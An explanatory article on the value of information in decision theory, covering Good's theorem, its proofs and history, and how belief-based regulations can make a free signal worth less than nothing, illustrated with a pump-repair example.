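# Negative value of information: when a rational decision maker avoids free information

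## Why free information normally cannot hurt

In decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know all the facts, the value of information measures how much an observation lowers the expected loss from the decision that follows. An engineer deciding whether to inspect a bridge before choosing repairs is in effect asking whether the inspection's value exceeds its price. The same comparison applies to a medical test or a market survey.

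An agent who minimises expected cost never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it acts. Philosophers call this result Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a three-page proof in 1967.

Yet people and organisations do turn down free information that is directly relevant to what they are about to do, and some of them have good reason. The harm usually comes after the observation, when a regulator forces the agent to act because its belief has changed, a future self acts on the new belief in a way the present self would not want, or somebody else reacts to what the agent now knows. The information then has negative value, meaning that the agent expects to do worse by looking. The proof of Good's theorem is the best guide to exactly where each of these cases departs from the ordinary one.

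### A decision with one unknown

A manager is in charge of a pump that is either sound or damaged. These two possibilities are the *states*, the ways the world may be that the manager cannot choose. A damaged pump will fail, at a cost of 100, unless she repairs it first. Repair costs 60. The problem has the same form as one in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints* (Pozzi, Malings and Minca, 2020), a paper on the regulation of engineering systems, but with rounder numbers.

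The manager's *belief* is the set of probabilities she gives to the states. With two states, she needs only one number, the probability of damage, $p$. Suppose her *prior*, the belief she holds before making any observation, is $p = 0.3$. Doing nothing then has an expected cost of 0.3 × 100 = 30, and repair costs 60 for certain, so she does nothing. In general, doing nothing has an expected cost of $100p$, which exceeds 60 when $p$ exceeds 0.6. A *policy* assigns an action to every belief, and her best policy is to repair the pump when $p$ is above 0.6 and do nothing when it is below.

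A *signal* is an observation whose result depends on the true state, perhaps with error. For example, a sensor might either raise an alarm or stay silent. Of 400 pumps like this one, 120 would be damaged and 280 sound, and the sensor would raise an alarm on 90 of the damaged pumps and 10 of the sound ones. Since 90 of the 100 pumps with an alarm are damaged, an alarm should raise the manager's belief that her pump is damaged from 0.3 to 0.9. Since 30 of the 300 silent cases are damaged, silence should lower it to 0.1. These new beliefs are her *posteriors*. Before she checks the sensor, she expects to reach 0.9 with probability 1/4 and 0.1 with probability 3/4. We call this sensor's output the strong signal.

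A cheaper sensor gives a weak signal. It raises an alarm on 100 of the 120 damaged pumps but also on 100 of the 280 sound ones. The belief that a pump is damaged is therefore 0.5 after an alarm and 0.1 after silence, and each outcome has probability 1/2.

The value of information is the expected cost without an observation minus the expected cost with it. Information is *free* if getting and processing it takes no money, time or effort. Without either sensor, the manager expects to pay 30. With the strong signal, she repairs after an alarm, at a cost of 60, and does nothing after silence, at an expected cost of 10. Her expected cost is then 1/4 × 60 + 3/4 × 10 = 22.5, so the strong signal is worth 7.5. With the weak signal, she does nothing in either case, because the probability after an alarm, 0.5, is still below the repair threshold of 0.6. Her expected cost is 50 after an alarm and 10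 after silence, which averages 30 again. The weak signal is worth 0 because it changes her beliefs but not her decision.

### Proof from the shape of the cost function

On a graph of expected cost against the belief $p$, doing nothing is a straight line that rises from 0 to 100, and repair is a flat line at 60. A manager who is free to choose takes whichever line is lower, so her cost follows the rising line up to $p = 0.6$ and the flat line from there on. This is the *cost function over beliefs* for her best policy, which gives the expected cost, at each belief, of following that policy from then on.

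Any number of states and actions gives the same kind of picture. If $L(x,a)$ is the cost of action $a$ in state $x$, and $b(x)$ is the probability that the agent gives to $x$, the lowest achievable cost is

$$V(b) = \min_a \sum_x b(x)\,L(x,a).$$

For each action, the sum is a straight line in $b$ (or a plane, when there are more than two states), and $V$ is the lower envelope of these lines or planes, meaning the lowest value among them at each $b$.

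A lower envelope of straight lines is always *concave*, which means that its value at an average of points is at least the average of its values at those points. To see why, suppose an agent's belief is the average of two others. The agent has to pick one action, and because the lines are straight, that action's expected loss at the middle belief is exactly the average of its expected losses at the two outer beliefs. An agent at either outer belief can take the same action, so it cannot do worse than that action would, and it may do better with a different one.

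The other half of the proof concerns where a signal can send a belief. The manager cannot expect to become more worried on balance by looking, or less. Her possible posteriors, weighted by their chances, average back to the prior: 1/4 × 0.9 + 3/4 × 0.1 = 0.3. This holds for any signal, since adding up the joint probabilities of a state with every possible result $y$ returns the probability of the state:

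$$\sum_y P(y)\,P(x \mid y) = \sum_y P(x,y) = P(x).$$

Pozzi and colleagues describe observing information as trading the prior for a randomly drawn posterior whose expected value is the prior.

A standard result, Jensen's inequality, joins the two halves. For a concave function, the average of the values is never more than the value at the average. Write $b_y$ for the posterior after result $y$ and $b$ for the prior. Then

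$$\sum_y P(y)\,V(b_y) \;\le\; V\Big(\sum_y P(y)\,b_y\Big) = V(b).$$

The left side is the expected cost with the observation, and the right side is the expected cost without it. The value of information is the right side minus the left, which cannot be negative.

The value also appears on the graph as the gap, at belief 0.3, between the cost function and the straight line joining its points at beliefs 0.1 and 0.9. The line's height there is 22.5, and the cost function is 7.5 higher. For the weak signal, the line joins the points at 0.1 and 0.5. The cost function is straight between those points, so the line coincides with it and the gap is zero.

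Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, gave the general condition that an observation is worth nothing exactly when all the posteriors it can produce lie on one straight stretch of the function. He called such an observation irrelevant to the decision, and "utterly irrelevant" if it cannot change the belief at all. The weak signal is irrelevant but not utterly irrelevant, so it could gain value if the stakes changed. If failure cost 150 instead of 100, the manager would repair whenever her probability of failure exceeded 0.4. An alarm, which raises that probability to 0.5, would then make her repair, and the weak signal would be worth 7.5.

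A perfect inspection, which always reveals the true state, lets her repair only when the pump is damaged. Her expected cost is then 0.3 × 60 = 18, so the inspection is worth 12. Savage showed that no observation can be worth more than this at the same prior. The value of perfect inspection is highest, at 24, for a manager who assigns a probability of 0.6 to damage and is therefore indifferent between the two actions, and it falls to zero for one who already knows the state.

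A signal that moves beliefs only slightly has little value, except under some regulations. At a prior of 0.6, a signal that moves the belief up or down by one percentage point with equal chance is worth 0.5. As the movement shrinks towards zero, so does the value. Pozzi and colleagues prove that this holds for every agent who is free to choose.

If the manager is risk-neutral, meaning that each unit of money counts the same to her, 7.5 is also the most she should pay for the strong signal. Otherwise the price of the sensor changes how much the later gains and losses matter to her, so she has to include the price in every outcome and solve the problem again. Savage likewise noted that subtracting the cost of an observation at the end is slightly wrong in almost every application, because the utility of money is not a straight line.

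### Proof by counting plans

Another proof uses neither a graph nor concavity. A *plan* is a rule, chosen by the agent before looking, that assigns an action to each possible result. With two actions and two results, the manager has four plans.

| Plan | Expected cost with the strong signal | Expected cost with the weak signal |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing whatever the result | 30 | 30 |
| Repair whatever the result | 60 | 60 |
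| Repair after an alarm only | 22.5 | 35 |
| Repair after silence only | 67.5 | 55 |

The top two rows are the choices she had without a sensor. If she looks, she keeps both and gains the other two. Adding options cannot make the best one worse, so the lowest expected cost can only fall or stay the same. In general, $A$ actions and $Y$ results give $A^Y$ plans, and in $A$ of them the action is the same for every result. In Savage's words, "the person is free to ignore the observation".

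If the manager had to repair whenever the weak sensor raised an alarm, her cost would be 35, which is worse than if she had never installed it. She loses nothing by having the sensor because she is free to ignore the alarm.

Savage's example is a shopper deciding whether to buy none, one, two or three pounds of grapes of uncertain quality. Without further evidence, the best choice is one pound, with an expected utility of 1. The shopper can first taste a grape or ask a neighbour's opinion, with five possible outcomes, from discouraging to encouraging. A plan sets a purchase for each outcome, so there are $4^5$, or 1,024, plans. The best is to buy 0, 1, 1, 2 or 3 pounds as the outcome improves. Its expected utility is about 1.26, so the evidence is worth about 0.26. Most of the other plans are poor, but the shopper can disregard them.

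Good's own argument is close to this one. He compared two calculations that use the same numbers in a different order. An agent who acts now averages over the possible results and then picks the best action, while an agent who looks first picks the best action for each result and then averages. As Schwarz notes in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the first quantity is the maximum of an average and the second is the average of the maxima, which is never smaller. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to taxation. Suppose a government wants the highest total income after tax and can choose either one tax regime for the whole United States or a separate regime for each state. If it chooses separately, it can give each state the regime that yields the most income there, so the total cannot be lower than under any uniform regime. The states correspond to the possible results of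 an observation, and the regimes to the agent's actions.

We can also compare two signals by counting. The weak sensor is equivalent to the strong one with noise added. Suppose we keep all the strong sensor's alarms and replace a random third of its silences with alarms. Among the 400 pumps, this adds alarms on 10 damaged pumps and 90 sound ones, bringing the totals to 100 damaged and 100 sound, the same as the weak sensor's. Anyone who owns the strong sensor can therefore imitate any plan based on the weak one, whatever the decision and costs.

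David Blackwell developed this idea into a theory. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it allows every pattern of expected losses that the other allows. An experiment is therefore more informative than any noisy copy of it. Blackwell also proved the converse, that the less informative experiment is a noisy copy of the more informative one, for problems with two states, and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein then proved the equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction. Kosenko (2021) presents the equivalence in terms of preferences, with the more informative experiment being the one that every expected-utility maximiser would choose. Good's theorem is the special case in which the less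 informative experiment is pure noise, which is equivalent to observing nothing.

The same reasoning applies to repeated decisions. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the state changes by chance from one period to the next and the agent sees it only through signals. An agent with more information can still follow any policy that uses less. Dixon (2026), in *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, states the theorem that extra information cannot reduce the value an optimal policy attains.

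### Losses that do not count against the theorem

Pozzi and colleagues set aside three kinds of often-cited experiences in which information seems to do harm. None is a case of negative value in the sense defined above.

A result can mislead on a particular occasion. Of the 400 pumps with the strong sensor, 10 are sound but set off an alarm, and the manager spends 60 on each that she would have saved by not looking. But she also repairs 90 damaged pumps that would otherwise have failed, and saves 40 on each. She gains 3,600 and loses 600, a net gain of 3,000, or 7.5 a pump. Good's theorem is about the average gain the agent expects before looking. Ahmed and Salow make the same point about a tip on a horse race, which may be wrong but is still better in expectation to listen to.

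Information that looks free may still take time to use. A manager with a hundred weak sensors would do well to switch them off, since each is worth nothing and takes a moment to check. Good limited the claim to cases where "the cost of collecting and using this evidence, although positive, can be ignored". In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms imagines an agent who is always offered one more free observation and can always postpone the decision. If the agent accepts every time, it never acts, so always accepting harms it even though no single observation does.

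Wheeler reports in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* that defenders of the theorem tend to answer every apparent exception by saying that the information was not really free. The reply is fair when they can identify the cost, such as time or attention. It is much weaker when the only evidence of a cost is that somebody declined to look, because then no behaviour could count against the theorem.

Finally, an agent may trust a sensor too much. Suppose that the manager has the weak sensor but thinks it is the strong one. At each alarm she believes that the probability of damage is 0.9, when the evidence supports only 0.5, and she pays for a repair. Her true expected cost is 35, which is 5 more than with no sensor. Under her mistaken model of the sensor, the observation had a positive value, so she had no reason to refuse it. Only someone with more accurate figures would have advised her to.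 Pozzi and colleagues reply that if she suspects the sensor is worse than its label, she should include that suspicion in her model. She will then discount the alarms properly, and the value of the observation will again be zero or more.

### Where the theorem came from

In 1921 John Maynard Keynes asked whether, of two equal probabilities, one should prefer to act on the one that rests on more evidence, and admitted that the question perplexed him. The Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey answered it later in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that stayed unpublished for some sixty years. Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, contains the graph described above, but upside down, because it plots advantage instead of the manager's cost. The curve bends upward, a straight line joins two points on it, and the vertical gap between the line and the curve is the gain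 from finding out.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, adds a forerunner whom most accounts omit. Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician who visited Cambridge in 1929–30, published a paper in 1931 on why people prefer probabilities based on a lot of data. She showed that when bettors must repeatedly choose between gambles, a better-informed bettor's total expected gain is at least as large as a worse-informed one's.

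Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954, within a general theory of choice that derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) made the value of information a practical tool for deciding how much data to buy.

Good was responding to a philosophical problem that A. J. Ayer raised in 1957 for the view that a probability is a logical relation between a claim and a body of evidence. On that view, the probability that a horse will win given that the champion jockey is riding is correct, and so is the probability given that fact and many others. Ayer could not see why a bettor should prefer the second probability. Good answered that a bettor who maximises expected utility will prefer it whenever the extra evidence is free to use. Torsell notes that Good also had to cover evidence the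 bettor already has. Good treated this evidence as a kind of record, so consulting it is another free observation.

### What the proof takes for granted

Skyrms went back over Good's proof and made most of its assumptions explicit, and other writers have since added to the list.

1. The agent ranks actions by expected utility (here, expected cost) in Savage's manner, with a sharp line between the states of the world and the acts open to the agent.
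2. The agent learns by conditionalisation, so that its new probability for anything is its old probability conditional on the fact it has learned.
3. The later self who has seen the result will choose the action that the present self would want in that event, and the present self is sure of this.
4. Looking changes neither the state nor what each action would bring about in each state. (Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello makes sure that a precious match is dry by lighting it.)
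5. The agent can recognise its evidence, in the sense that whichever result it gets, it knows that it got that one and none of the others.

These assumptions all seem harmless in the case of a manager and a pump. The second is also stronger than the proof needs. Skyrms shows that the agent need not be able to put what it learns into words, or say in advance what sort of experience will change its mind. It only needs to regard the coming change of belief as genuine learning, so that its present probabilities are the average of the ones it expects to have. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) also mention a technical requirement that the prior be a proper probability distribution, whose probabilities add up correctly over infinitely many cases. A problem with finitely many states meets this requirement automatically.

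Ahmed and Salow accept that Good's proof is valid but conclude from their counterexamples that some premise must be open to doubt. They single out the requirement that agents recognise their evidence, which they argue fails for someone who glances at a clock face without markings. Schwarz questions an earlier step, the formula for the value of looking. Good weights each possible result by the agent's current probability for it, but Schwarz argues that the right weight is its probability on the supposition that the agent looks. The two probabilities are the same when a sensor is used to check a pump, because the pump was damaged or sound before anyone thought of inspecting it. They differ if somebody has predicted whether the agent will look and has set the payoffs according to that prediction.

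## The general condition: later choices the agent would not make now

Good's proof assumes that the manager will act on each new belief as she would now want to. Suppose instead that a regulator now requires her to repair the pump whenever the probability of damage exceeds 0.35, although she would choose to repair it only above 0.6. Her prior is 0.3, so the requirement does not affect her yet. She does nothing and expects to pay 30.

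If she checks the weak sensor, an alarm will raise her belief to 0.5 and oblige her to pay 60 for a repair, although doing nothing would cost her 50 on average. Her best remaining plan is to repair only after an alarm, at an expected cost of 35. The signal was worth 0 when she was free to choose but is now worth −5, so she would pay up to 5 to keep the sensor switched off.

The figures would be the same without the regulator's rule if she knew she would panic at a belief of 0.5 and order the repair anyway. The loss arises because the policy she will follow differs from her best one at a belief the signal can produce.

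### Where the loss comes from

Write $V(b)$, as before, for the expected cost at belief $b$ under the best policy, and $V_\pi(b)$ for the expected cost under the policy $\pi$ that the agent will actually follow. The difference, $D(b) = V_\pi(b) - V(b)$, is the extra cost of the actual policy. It is never negative, because no policy does better than the best one. For an agent who will follow $\pi$, the value of a signal is

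$$\text{VoI}_\pi = V_\pi(b) - \sum_y P(y)\,V_\pi(b_y).$$

Replacing $V_\pi$ with $V + D$ and collecting terms gives

$$\text{VoI}_\pi = \Big[V(b) - \sum_y P(y)\,V(b_y)\Big] + D(b) - \sum_y P(y)\,D(b_y).$$

The value of a free signal equals its value under the best policy, plus the utility the agent loses at the prior by following its actual policy instead of the best one, minus the expected loss at the posterior. The first term is never negative, by Good's theorem. The signal therefore has negative value when it raises the expected loss from bad later choices by more than its value under the best policy.

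| Prior and signal | Value under the best policy | Extra cost at the prior | Expected extra cost at the posterior | Value under the 0.35 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, weak signal | 0 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| 0.3, strong signal | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 0.5, perfect inspection | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |

The strong signal keeps its full value because it moves the manager to 0.1 or 0.9, where the rule and her own judgement agree. If she starts at 0.5, the rule already requires a repair she does not want. A perfect inspection is worth 10 more to her than to someone not bound by the rule, because it also ensures that the rule no longer forces an unwanted repair.

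Pozzi and colleagues derive this decomposition for regulated agents and draw two consequences from it. If the agent's actual policy agrees with the best policy at the prior, the signal cannot be worth more to the agent than to a free agent. If the two policies agree at every posterior the signal can produce, it cannot be worth less to the agent than to a free agent. Perfect information meets the second condition as long as the agent acts well once it is certain of the state, so partial information can be harmful even when perfect information is not.

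The same arithmetic applies when someone else acts on the results. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, split the experimenter's expected loss into the loss under the best action and an "incompatibility cost", the average of $D$ over the possible data. In one of their simulations, a sponsor plans a drug trial, and a regulator will approve the drug only if it passes a fixed statistical test. Under the sponsor's prior beliefs, immediate approval has an expected benefit of about 87 million euros, so a sponsor who assumed the regulator would act on those beliefs would run no trial. But without a trial the drug cannot pass the test, and the sponsor gets nothing. The best single-stage trial planned for the actual test has an expected net benefit of about 52 million euros. All of that benefit comes from $D(b)$, the cost of facing the test without data.

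### Why a non-concave cost function always allows harm

The 0.35 rule makes the manager's cost function jump from 35 to 60 at that belief, so the function is no longer concave. Good's theorem relied on concavity, so its proof does not apply here, but that alone does not show that information can hurt. *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints* (Li and Pozzi, 2021) shows that for every non-concave cost function, there is at least one belief and one signal for which the value of information is negative.

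A signal with two outcomes is enough. If $V_\pi$ is not concave, there are two beliefs $b_1$ and $b_2$, and a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, such that the cost at the belief between them, $b = \lambda b_1 + (1-\lambda) b_2$, is below the average of the costs at the two ends:

$$V_\pi(b) < \lambda V_\pi(b_1) + (1-\lambda) V_\pi(b_2).$$

An agent with belief $b$ does worse, on average, with a signal that moves it to $b_1$ with probability $\lambda$ and to $b_2$ otherwise. We can always build such a signal from a sensor that, in state $x$, stays silent with probability $\lambda b_1(x)/b(x)$ and raises an alarm with probability $(1-\lambda) b_2(x)/b(x)$. The two probabilities add up to 1. By Bayes' rule, silence has total probability $\lambda$ and leads to $b_1$, while an alarm leads to $b_2$.

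For the pump, with $b = 0.3$, $b_1 = 0.1$, $b_2 = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1/2$, the recipe gives the weak sensor, which raises an alarm on 5/6 of damaged pumps (100 of 120) and 5/14 of sound ones (100 of 280).

Li and Pozzi choose the belief to suit the function, whereas Iqbal and Rainforth prove a result for any prior that gives every state a nonzero probability, provided that there are finitely many states and the policy depends only on the belief. They show that a more informative signal, in Blackwell's sense, never raises the expected cost if and only if the cost function is concave. A manager who starts at 0.5 illustrates the difference between the two results. She already pays 60, the most the rule can cost her, so no signal can leave her worse off than having none. An inspection that would move her to 0.3 or 0.7 with equal chance lowers her expected cost to 45. But if she also checks the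 weak sensor whenever she lands on 0.3, her expected cost there rises from 30 to 35 and her overall expected cost rises to 47.5, so she is better off with the inspection alone.

Iqbal and Rainforth also find that uncertainty about the rule can sometimes remove the problem. Suppose the manager thinks that the regulator's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.6, and that no sensor reading would tell her more about it. At a belief $p$ below 0.6, she expects the rule to force a repair with probability $p/0.6$, so her expected cost is

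$$60\cdot\frac{p}{0.6} + 100p\Big(1 - \frac{p}{0.6}\Big) = 200p - \frac{500}{3}p^2.$$

This curve bends downward and joins the flat line at 60 without a jump or a kink, so her cost function is concave. The weak signal is now worth about 6.7 to her. Not knowing the threshold raises her expected cost at the prior from 30 to 45, but she has no reason to refuse information.

### "She can always ignore it"

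The natural objection is that the manager could look at the sensor and then ignore it. If she did nothing whatever it showed, she would still expect to pay 30. The plan-counting proof of Good's theorem relies on this fact, that the plans that ignore the signal are still available after looking.

But ignoring a signal is a later choice. To ignore an alarm, the manager has to do nothing at a belief of 0.5, which the rule forbids. Without a rule, her later self has to choose to ignore the alarm. If she wants the repair by then, she may see no reason to forgo it just because her earlier self would have preferred that. Ahmed and Salow report a similar reply to the criticism that people who pay to avoid information waste their money, because they could have had the same option for nothing. The reply is that the free option was never really available, since these people knew they would not take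 it after looking.

Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, models an agent whose evidence supports a set of probabilities and who ranks plans by their worst expected result across that set. The value of information is never negative if the agent may use plans that ignore the signal, but it can be negative otherwise. Iskandar's example amounts to a choice between a safe option that pays 0 and a bet that pays 1 if a hidden coin matches a visible one and −1 if it does not. The agent knows that the coins either always match or always differ, but has no idea which. Without looking, it takes the safe option. If it looked and had to bet when the visible coin showed one face and play safe when it showed the other, it would gain 1/2 on average if the coins match and lose 1/2 if they differ. Its worst expected result would fall from 0 to −1/2.

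The objection holds in many ordinary settings. Iskandar notes that an analyst who uses the value of information to set research priorities is always free not to act on inconclusive evidence. Even then, the agent has to stick to the plan of ignoring the signal. The result assumes that it will, because the agent chooses a whole plan before the signal arrives.

### Agents who keep to their plans

In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye turns that assumption into a general principle. Ye calls an agent resolute if it is certain that, whichever observation it makes, it will follow the plan that looked best beforehand among those the observation makes available. Ye argues that a resolute agent should always prefer the more informative of two free observations.

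The argument begins with the claim that more evidence means more options. For example, a 90% reliable weather forecast gives someone more options than an 80% reliable one. Anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella has the same four plans with either forecast, but only the better one lets them have an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. The better forecast can also be used to reproduce the worse one, just as the strong sensor could be used to reproduce the weak one.

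Extra options are guaranteed to be harmless only if the agent ranks them the same way after looking. Ye imagines an observation that adds a plan $c$ to the plans $a$ and $b$. Beforehand, the agent ranks $c$ above $b$ and $b$ above $a$. If looking reverses the ranking, the agent ends up with $a$, whereas it would have had $b$ without looking. A resolute agent avoids this by carrying out $c$ even if its ranking has changed.

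An agent who minimises expected cost and conditionalises needs no special resolve, as long as nobody restricts its choices. The expected cost of a plan $\delta$ is

$$\sum_y P(y)\Big[\sum_x b_y(x)\,L\big(x,\delta(y)\big)\Big].$$

Each possible result has its own bracket, so the best plan minimises each bracket separately. It therefore assigns to each result $y$ the action the agent will want when it holds the belief $b_y$. Good's theorem is the special case in which the agent's earlier and later choices automatically agree.

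Ye's principle also covers agents whom the theorem does not, such as those with unusual attitudes to risk and those who cannot tell exactly what evidence they have received. It even covers agents who doubt that they will update their beliefs correctly, because a plan fixed in advance does not depend on their doing so. *Preference for Information and Dynamic Consistency* (Grant, Kajii and Polak) gives conditions under which a dynamically consistent agent always prefers the more informative signal, without assuming the independence axiom, the part of expected-utility theory that most rival theories drop.

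It is hard to be certain of one's resolve. A commitment device can supply that certainty, such as a machine that carries out the plan without letting the agent reconsider. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality alone can supply it. Edward McClennen and David Gauthier hold that a rational person chooses the best plan and then carries it out. Patrick Maher and Teddy Seidenfeld hold that a rational person treats later preferences as a fact to plan around. It seems inconsistent to judge that one should do $a$ if an event happens, and then not do it when the event happens. But resolute people must sometimes act against what they prefer at the time. Ye takes no side, and an agent deciding whether to look does not need to either, because it only has to predict what it will do. Someone who believes in keeping to plans but expects to abandon this one still has a reason not to look.

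Resolve does not help the regulated manager. Without the weak sensor, she can do nothing, at an expected cost of 30, or repair, at 60. If she looks, the rule requires a repair after an alarm, so she can no longer plan to do nothing whatever the sensor shows, and her best remaining plan has an expected cost of 35. Ye's argument assumes an agent who is free to follow any plan the observation makes possible, so the principle does not apply to her unless the regulator exempts her.

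### Making an action depend on the facts without learning them

Ahmed and Salow defend a weaker principle, Conditionality. It holds that a rational agent will make its action depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can freely do so. A question is a set of possible answers of which exactly one is true. The agent may choose any pattern of dependence, including taking the same action whatever the answer, and it need never learn the answer. In their example, someone betting on a coin through a computer can program the computer to choose heads or tails according to what the coin is made of.

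The proof needs only a consistent ranking of the options and the fact that a larger menu cannot have a worse best option. It makes no assumption about how the agent learns or what it will want later. The manager could benefit from connecting the sensor directly to an automatic repair system and never seeing the readings. Her own belief would stay at 0.3, so a rule that applies only to her belief would not affect her. With the strong sensor, she would set the system to repair after an alarm, at an expected cost of 22.5. With the weak one, she would set it to do nothing, at an expected cost of 30. Neither sensor would make her worse off, although looking at the weak one would raise her expected cost by 5.

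Ahmed and Salow show that Good's theorem follows from Conditionality and two further premises. The first, Questions, is that every observation gives the complete answer to some question that the agent could have specified in advance. A glance at an unmarked clock violates it. The second, Equivalence, is that choosing after learning the answer leads to the same outcome as deciding in advance what to do for each answer. Some attitudes to risk violate this, and so does the manager's rule, since she pays 35 if she chooses after looking and 30 if she chooses in advance. Conditionality therefore supports Good's theorem only in cases where both premises hold.

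Ye objects that Conditionality is too weak even in ordinary cases, because an agent who decides at once also makes its action depend on the answer to a question, even if the question is as trivial as whether a two-headed coin would land heads. The objection seems unfair, because Ahmed and Salow's formal result covers every question, so an informative question gives the agent a menu of options at least as good as a trivial one does. But Ye is right that the principle does not cover observations that do not answer a question exactly.

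### Two routes to a negative value

So far, looking has changed only which action the manager takes. Checking the sensor did not make the pump more likely to fail or change the repair cost of 60. Looking can also change the results of an action, by altering payoffs or events or by causing other people to behave differently. *Subsidy design for better social outcomes* (2024) discusses cases in which two agents each maintain one part of a shared system, and inspecting a part can leave one of them worse off, depending on the repair decisions both then make. *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) gives an example in which a principal loses by informing an agent, because the agent then switches to an act the principal likes less.

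To tell the two routes apart, suppose the agent acts after looking exactly as it would have without looking. If its expected cost is unchanged, any loss from looking comes through its later choices, and the decomposition shows where. If its expected cost changes, looking has effects of its own, and the agent may lose even if it keeps to a plan or makes the best choice at every posterior. Ye excludes such cases by defining an observation as free only if neither making it nor its result affects the utility of any outcome.

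The line between the routes depends partly on how we describe the case. Pozzi and colleagues point out that we could replace a rule against opening an unsafe building with police who block the door when the probability of failure is too high. The owner is then formally free to choose, and the constraint comes from other people reacting to what is known. The costs are the same under both descriptions, but the remedies may differ. An agent who fears its own later choices can bind itself in advance or leave the decision to a device, while one who fears other people's reactions needs to get the information in secret.

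## Rules that force an action when the believed risk is too high

Pump failures often hurt people other than the owner. Suppose a failure costs the manager 100 and also floods a neighbour's cellar, at a cost of 50 that she does not pay. The two losses together justify a repair when $150p$ exceeds the repair cost of 60, so when the probability of damage is above 0.4. The manager counts only her own loss and would wait until the probability passes 0.6. A regulator can correct this by requiring a repair at any belief above 0.4.

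Pozzi and colleagues call this an *epistemic constraint*, a rule that requires or forbids an action depending on what the agent believes. They suggest that regulators impose such rules because owners may not count all of society's losses when they decide. The limit of 0.4 makes the manager repair whenever society would want her to, given her belief. But she still has some control over what she believes, because nobody requires her to check a sensor.

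### Why the rule does not fit into a table of costs

Most rules can be written as costs that depend on the state and the action. If the regulator forbids running a damaged pump, we can give that combination of state and action an infinite cost, and we can do the same for any combination that would exceed a budget. Good's theorem holds for every table of costs, so these rules never give a signal a negative value.

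By contrast, no table of costs can reproduce a limit on belief. Whatever doing nothing costs in each state, its expected cost is a straight line in $p$. The rule changes nothing below 0.4, so the line must equal $100p$ there, and therefore everywhere. At a belief of 0.5, doing nothing would still cost 50, less than a repair, so the manager would still choose it even though the rule forbids it.

The problem disappears when the manager is certain of the state, because the action the rule requires then depends only on the state.

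### Avoidance below the limit, overvaluation above it

At a prior belief of 0.3, each sensor has the same value to the manager under a limit of 0.4 as under the earlier limit of 0.35, because neither sensor leads to a belief between the two limits. The weak signal is worth −5 and the strong one 7.5. Without the weak signal, society expects to lose 0.3 × 150 = 45. With it, society loses 60 after an alarm and expects to lose 15 after silence, an average of 37.5. The weak signal is therefore worth 7.5 to society, but the manager would pay 5 to prevent it.

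Now suppose that her belief is 0.45, so the rule already requires a repair, at a cost of 60. Of 400 pumps like this one, 180 are damaged and 220 are sound, and another weak sensor would raise an alarm on 110 of the damaged ones and 90 of the sound ones. An alarm would raise her belief to 0.55 and silence would lower it to 0.35, and the two are equally likely. A manager free to choose would do nothing in either case, so the signal would be worth nothing to her. Under the rule, the manager must still repair after an alarm but not after silence, so her expected cost falls from 60 to (35 + 60)/2 = 47.5, and the signal is worth 12.5.

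This is *overvaluation of information*, paying far more for a signal than its effect on decision quality justifies, because it may lift a constraint. The signal is worth only 3.75 to society, which expects to lose 52.5 if she skips the repair at 0.35. If the sensor cost 10, she would buy it and society would be 6.25 worse off.

Both effects occur because her cost function now jumps from 40 at the limit to 60 just above it. Society's cost function doesn't jump there, because $150p$ equals 60 at a belief of 0.4.

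Near the jump, even a signal that barely moves the belief can have a large positive or negative value. Suppose a signal moves the belief up or down by one percentage point with equal chance. At 0.4, it is worth −9.5 to the manager, since half the time it forces a repair. At 0.405, where she already has to repair, it is worth 10.25. As the movement shrinks, these values approach −10 and 10, half the size of the jump, instead of zero, provided her belief stays close enough to the limit for the signal to carry it across. A lopsided signal can do more harm. Suppose one raises her belief from 0.4 to 0.4001 with probability 0.99 and otherwise lowers it to 0.3901. She learns almost nothing but will almost certainly have to repair, so the signal is worth about −19.8.

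Pozzi and colleagues work through an example of an asset whose failure would cost the owner three times as much as a repair. Without the rule, the owner would repair when the probability of failure exceeds 1/3, but the rule requires a repair above 0.1. At that limit, the owner's expected cost jumps by 70% of the repair cost, from 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 repair costs just below it to one repair cost just above it. The signal is a sensor reading that averages one unit higher on a damaged asset than on an intact one, with a random error that has a standard deviation of one unit.

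This owner would pay up to 14% of the repair cost to avoid the reading when the believed risk is just below the limit, and up to 56% to get it when the risk is just above. An unregulated owner with the same belief would pay only about 1% to get it. As the sensor's error grows and the reading becomes almost uninformative, the largest payment on both sides approaches 35%, which is half of the jump in expected cost at the limit. If the legal limit is close to zero, the jump is nearly the whole repair cost, and in extreme cases an owner would pay nearly that much to get or avoid a lopsided signal that barely changes the belief.

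Pozzi and colleagues chose these high probabilities to make their graphs readable, and real structures fail far less often. But the jump can be large even when probabilities are low, because it equals the repair cost times one minus the ratio of the legal limit to the owner's own threshold. If the owner would repair at a failure probability of 1 in 100 and the legal limit is 1 in 1,000, the jump is 90% of the repair cost.

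### Whether the regulator sees the result

All this assumes that the regulator learns what the manager learns. Li and Pozzi state outright that all information is public and that the agent must share it with the regulator. The earlier paper only implies this.

If the manager could check the weak sensor in secret when the believed risk is 0.3, an alarm would raise her own belief to 0.5 but leave the regulator's at 0.3. She could then leave the pump alone, and the signal would again be worth 0. Secrecy would not prevent overvaluation, however. At a believed risk of 0.45, she would check the sensor and report the result only if it stayed silent, which would free her from the repair. The signal would still be worth 12.5.

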